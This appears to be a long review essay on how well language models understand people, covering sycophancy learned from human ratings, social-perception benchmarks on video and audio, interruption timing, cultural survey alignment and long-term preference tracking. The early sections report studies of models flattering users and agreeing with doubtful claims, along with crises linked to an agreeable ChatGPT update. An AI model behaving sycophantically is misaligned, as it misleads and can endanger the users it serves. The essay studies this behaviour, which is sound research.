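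Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. Such cases can't prove that the chatbot caused a crisis, and the withdrawn update was in use for only a few days, but they show that a thumbs-up can leave out a lot about how a user is doing.

A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined three sets of human ratings and found that people only slightly preferred the more agreeable answer, by 10.6 points in the first set, 8.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right, which complicates the idea that raters simply enjoy flattery. The preference also depended a good deal on who did the rating. When a user made an unfounded moral claim, visitors to a public website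 for comparing chatbots favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters recruited in five countries for a study of differing values slightly favored the less agreeable one.

Removing flattery from the ratings may not solve the problem either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models learned sycophancy from data with no blatant examples of it. The preferred answers agreed with the user 5.93% of the time and the rejected ones 6.41%, so the models were not just copying a general preference for agreement in the data.

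Information about the user makes sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before a message that invited the model to agree with something doubtful. Across 14 models, unwarranted agreement rose by 7.0 points on average, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. In the persuasion studies, facts about the listener made the models little or no more persuasive. These models apparently use such facts more when agreeing with people than when persuading them.

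### Pleasing people and caring about them

A model that earns high ratings has learned a good deal about raters, such as which corrections will hurt and which phrases will sound kind. But a reward model trained on those ratings can score a helpful answer above one that merely sounds helpful only when raters can tell the difference. If someone is about to put her savings into a café that will probably fail, an adviser who cared about her would warn her, even if she would give the warning a thumbs-down. But she may give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up, and she is unlikely to come back a year later to change the rating if the café has closed.

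High ratings are therefore evidence that a model knows what people like, but a model, like a swindler, could know this without caring about them. If raters reward honest corrections, a model will learn to make them, so we can infer little about its aims from its honesty. Developers can reduce sycophancy by adding other rewards, such as one for correct answers, but this also changes the model's behavior without revealing its aims.

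### Images and sound

Most leading models now also train on images, and many train on sound, so a high score by GPT-5 or Gemini on a social test can't prove that text alone is enough, even when the test is written. The cleanest evidence about text comes from weaker models trained on nothing else, such as GPT-3 and the OLMo 2 base models.

Training on images does not seem to explain much of the success on written tests. In Binz and colleagues' comparison, models with added training on images predicted people's responses slightly worse than their text-only base models did (d = 0.07). But the image training was added after the base model had been trained, and models have little chance to use what they have learned about faces or voices in written experiments.

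### What survives of the practice objection

The practice objection is now much weaker as a claim about knowledge. Base models get no feedback from people on their own attempts, yet the larger ones can in many cases track what someone falsely believes, and they are better than models trained on human ratings at predicting how people bargain and retaliate.

The objection is stronger as a claim about dealing with people. The persuasion contests did not include a base model, so nobody knows how well a model trained only on text would do against the debaters. Researchers could test this by having a base model continue a transcript in the persuader's role. Until they do, defenders of the objection can fairly say that some of the winners' skill came from human feedback.

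That feedback also has a gap that Shanteau's research on expertise would lead us to expect. Ratings and A/B tests quickly give a model's developers plenty of information about whether people like its answers, but much less about what happened to a particular person who followed the advice. Parole officers, similarly, seldom learn how their cases turn out, and hearing whether offenders enjoyed their interviews would not help the officers judge them better.

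## What text leaves out

A model learns things from human ratings that it can't learn from reading. Text also has gaps, because people seldom write down their tone of voice or how long they paused, some people write very little, and nobody's writing fully records how they behave. Researchers can check whether some of these gaps are closing by studying models that also train on images, sound or video.

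### Friends or strangers

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models can tell if two people already know each other. Each pair discussed a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Acquaintances and strangers got the same kind of question, so the topic revealed little about whether they knew each other. The researchers cut a 20-second clip from each of 96 conversations and presented each one as a transcript, as sound, or as video with sound. About 90 Americans judged the clips in each format. The "crowd" column shows how often their majority vote was right.

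| Format | One person, on average | Crowd | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, and neither the crowd nor any model did reliably better than that with a transcript. In all three formats, the difference between the best model and the crowd could be due to chance. Seeing the speakers helped people but not the best model. Google's Gemini Pro dropped from 66.7% with sound alone to 57.3% with video.

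The models' scores partly reflect a habit of answering "strangers." With video, the best model recognized 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other, while the crowd was about equally good at both. Psychologists separate this kind of bias from the ability to tell two things apart by calculating

d′ = z(share of acquainted pairs recognized) − z(share of strangers mistaken for acquaintances)

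where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. The best video model had a d′ of 1.12 and the crowd 1.16. Under the usual assumptions, a judge with no bias would be right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ turns a position on the curve back into a share. That comes to about 71% for the model, level with the crowd. For the best model on sound alone, with a d′ of 1.21, it comes to about 73%, well above the crowd's 63.5%. So models may already pick up as much from voices as people do, but they gain less from what they see.

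### Film scenes and sales calls

Models do better when actors are performing for the camera. In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4.1 rate 136 social features, such as dominance or crying, in 234 short film clips. The model received only eight still frames and a transcript of each clip. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.74 with the average human rating, compared with 0.66 for a single viewer and 0.81 between two groups of five viewers. It did well on crying (0.93) and worst on whether someone was ignoring someone else (0.27), which is hard to see in eight stills. It also did worse than a single viewer on yelling and whispering, which it couldn't hear.

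People are harder to read in ordinary conversation. *Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026) tests models on clips from online videos, sales calls and video chats, in which trained raters marked ten signals, including hesitation, skepticism and interest. The scoring gives partial credit for near misses, such as answering "uncertainty" when the raters marked "hesitation." The best general-purpose model scored 40.9 out of 100, and five trained raters working alone averaged 38.9 on a sample of the clips. Ravi and colleagues decline to rank people against models, because the reference answers pool several raters who had also followed the surrounding conversation. The raters often disagreed, especially about interest and skepticism, so the task is hard partly because the signals are ambiguous.

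*MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) asks more factual questions, such as who is speaking to whom and whom "she" refers to. Gemini 4 Argon, one of the newest models, answered 66.35% of the main questions correctly. It often failed to notice when a speaker turned from the person wearing the camera to someone else.

Both studies also trained small open models on labeled video:

| Test | Best general-purpose model | Small model before training | Small model after training |
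|---|---|---|---|
| Social signals | 40.9 | 20.5 | 44.0 |
| Who speaks to whom | 66.35% | 37.59% | 62.95% |

The training set for social signals was only about 20 hours of video, half of it labeled by experts and half by another model. Muting the sound or blacking out the picture cut the trained model's score by at least half, so it apparently used both.

Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, found that training a video model on human judgments can teach it things that written descriptions leave out. They showed 245 participants three clips at a time, drawn from 250 three-second clips of two people together, and asked which was the odd one out. Written captions predicted these choices better than any of 14 programs trained on images or video. After further training on the human choices, the best video program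 explained 17.2% of the variation in how similar people found the clips, compared with 13.4% for captions and a practical maximum of about 21%. Training the program to imitate the captions instead did not produce this gain.

These results support only part of the embodiment objection. A system needs something like eyes and ears to catch what a transcript omits. But none of these programs has a body, and a modest amount of labeled video improved them a great deal, so their main limitation seems to be a lack of suitable data.

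### When the voice contradicts the words

A model that can hear may still rely on the words. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested small models on 620 clips in which the words mostly point to the wrong answer. A model that read only the text got 5.5% of these right. General-purpose models that could also see or hear the speaker did better, but the best reached only 32.7% without further training. Two systems trained on clips from the same collections scored about 59% and 62%, though always answering "negative" would also have scored about 62%.

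Sarcasm works the same way, since "lovely weather" can mean the opposite when drawled. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did reasonably well from the sound of speech alone but largely ignored it once they also had the text. This looks like a side effect of learning mostly from text, where the words are usually the best evidence.

People aren't always good at this either. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), the typical listener scored 63% at judging the emotion in a single remark, but 90% at noticing a shift in emotion during a conversation. Gemini models did well at matching replies to recordings but scored close to chance when choosing between two options. A model that detects the difference in one format and not in another probably has some of the knowledge but uses it unreliably, as GPT-4o did with Mary's moldy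 chips.

### Counting mugs

Social tests can't show whether a model misreads people or just misreads pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, partly because 58% of the questions included a picture. But 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and a model with that weakness could easily mistake whom someone is pointing at.

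The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a question as correct only if a model answered four versions of it correctly four times each, and the average for these five fell to 86%. If each try had an independent 2% chance of error, a model would get all 16 tries right on only 72% of the questions (0.98¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions, which a model may get wrong every time.

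People would not be perfect at this either. When individuals answered one version of each question, they got 90.8% right, fewer than the best models did, and nobody asked them to repeat the test. People and models also tend to make mistakes on different kinds of questions. In the larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on pictures, where models are least accurate.

Longer reasoning doesn't help models much with visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on the strict 16-try measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. New versions of models have helped much more, and the gap is shrinking quickly even though the models still have no bodies. On the visual questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 90.2%, while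 Claude Fable went from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2.

### Knowing when to speak

Models that listen and talk at the same time have to decide when to interrupt, which a reader never does. In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) played these models monologues in which the speaker asked a question, stated a falsehood or announced something dangerous. The models were much more likely to start talking after a direct question or a silence than after a falsehood or a mention of danger. Telling two of them beforehand to interrupt if the speaker said anything wrong or unsafe made almost no difference.

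The researchers also gave these two models ten seconds of silence to reply. Only about 15% of the replies to a false claim challenged it, and between 4% and 7% of the replies to a danger contained a warning. Both models were small and open, and the researchers did not test human listeners. People also let many false claims pass out of politeness, though presumably fewer would fail to warn a friend of danger. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems, including commercial ones such as GPT-Realtime-2.1, and also found uneven skill at joining a conversation and weak follow-through afterwards. The systems adapted little to the different customs of meetings, interviews and casual talk.

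The practice objection is stronger here than it is for faces, because the right moment to speak depends on what the other person is doing at that moment. But recordings of conversations contain millions of well-timed interruptions that a model can learn from. Practice may be needed mainly to turn that knowledge into a habit.

### People who write little

If only tourists write about a fishing village, a model trained on their accounts will learn what tourists notice there but little about what the villagers argue about at supper. A model can get a similarly one-sided picture of a whole country.

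Surveys offer a check on text because they also reach people who never publish anything. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest round of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 people in each. The survey's organizers translate the questions into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language.

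The language of a prompt doesn't specify whose views a model should give. Arabic is spoken in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, for example, so *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) names the country in the prompt and compares the answers with that country's survey results. People within a country also differ, so *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with Europeans of different social backgrounds.

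*Clash of Languages* (2026) tested models on 14 topics and found that what they treat as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. The shifts did not detectably correlate with the values that speakers of each language report in the World Values Survey. But with only 16 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. For now, it gives no reason to think that prompting a model in Turkish, for example, makes it answer more like a Turkish speaker.

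Information from the people themselves is more promising. Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey answers reduced the education gap in Claude's simulations of Americans. Developers can also train a model further. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the personas that models simulate worst. But a survey covers a limited set of questions, and a model trained on the answers may learn little else about the respondents.

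Closing this gap will take more and better data, and nothing about it suggests that a body would help. A larger model can't recover opinions that nobody recorded, so there is less reason to expect this gap to close by itself than the one in vision. Video data could have the same gap. The conversations in *Social Signal Bench* are all in English, the raters in *FriendBench* all lived in the United States, and Garcia and Isik's participants came from an American university's research pool, with an average age of 19.5. A model that learns what boredom or friendship looks like from such people may misread people elsewhere.

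### Habits that people don't describe

People laugh constantly but rarely write about it in detail. Girard and colleagues cite research by Smoski and Bachorowski (2003) showing that friends are more likely than strangers to laugh together or immediately after one another. They also cite work showing that people who feel connected reply to each other faster, and that outsiders can hear this. Someone describing a dinner might write that everybody laughed, but would hardly note who started half a second after the others. A transcript of an ordinary conversation would often reveal a friendship in other ways, such as a shared memory. The *FriendBench* conversations gave little opportunity for that, so the signs of friendship were mainly cues that people don't write down.

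People also describe themselves in ways that don't match their behavior. The judges in *FriendBench* answered a questionnaire on how well they understand other people, and their answers had almost no correlation with their accuracy when they heard the clips (0.03) or watched them (−0.12). A model that relied on such self-descriptions would misjudge who reads people well. The result is weaker than it looks, though, because the judges differed little in real skill and each saw only 32 clips. It does fit the finding that two hours of interviews did not help Claude predict how people would play games for money.

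Recordings can capture much of what people do but don't describe. To learn how people's actions differ from their words, a model needs records of both for the same people, which are much rarer than records of either alone. The model doesn't need a body or its own experiments in either case, although running experiments would be one way to get the records.

### Six months with one person

Old friends know things about each other that a biography leaves out, and they notice when those things change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can notice such changes, using 360 simulated users who each chatted with an assistant for six months. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says that her preference has changed. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked.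 The model has to choose the reply that suits her now from five options, which often include one that suits her old preference.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main comparison, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores could fall that low because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. On average, models scored only 2.7 points higher on questions about unchanged preferences than on those about changed ones. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly. Models do fail to update, but this accounts for only a small part of their low scores.

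Memory isn't the whole problem either. On 200 of the questions, the researchers gave two newer models only the conversations that mattered.

| Model | Full six months | Relevant conversations only | Gain from one sentence stating the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 27.0% | 22 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 58.0% | 11 points |

Both models could use the new preference once someone stated it, but they often failed to infer it. Gemini 4 Argon's score may be a sign of progress, but GPT-6 Astra's is not, and the 200 questions differ too much from the full test to establish a trend.

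Still, sticking with what a user last said is often sensible. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences before and after planned events. A large shift in several related preferences followed only 17.5% of the events, but 59% of the test questions were about a preference that had changed. An assistant that assumed every promotion had changed its user's tastes would usually be wrong. This doesn't justify all the errors, since many of the simulated users revealed the new preference in later chats, and the models did not reliably do better when users had revealed it more often.

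A friend who was unsure what the chief executive wanted would ask her, or would start a Socratic discussion and see her look at her watch, but the test allows neither. The practice objection is strongest here, because text about other chief executives can't settle what this one wants today. But the practice the model needs is with her, and it may take only a question and an answer. A model that has learned about people in general from text could start from that knowledge, as long as it asks her and remembers what she said.
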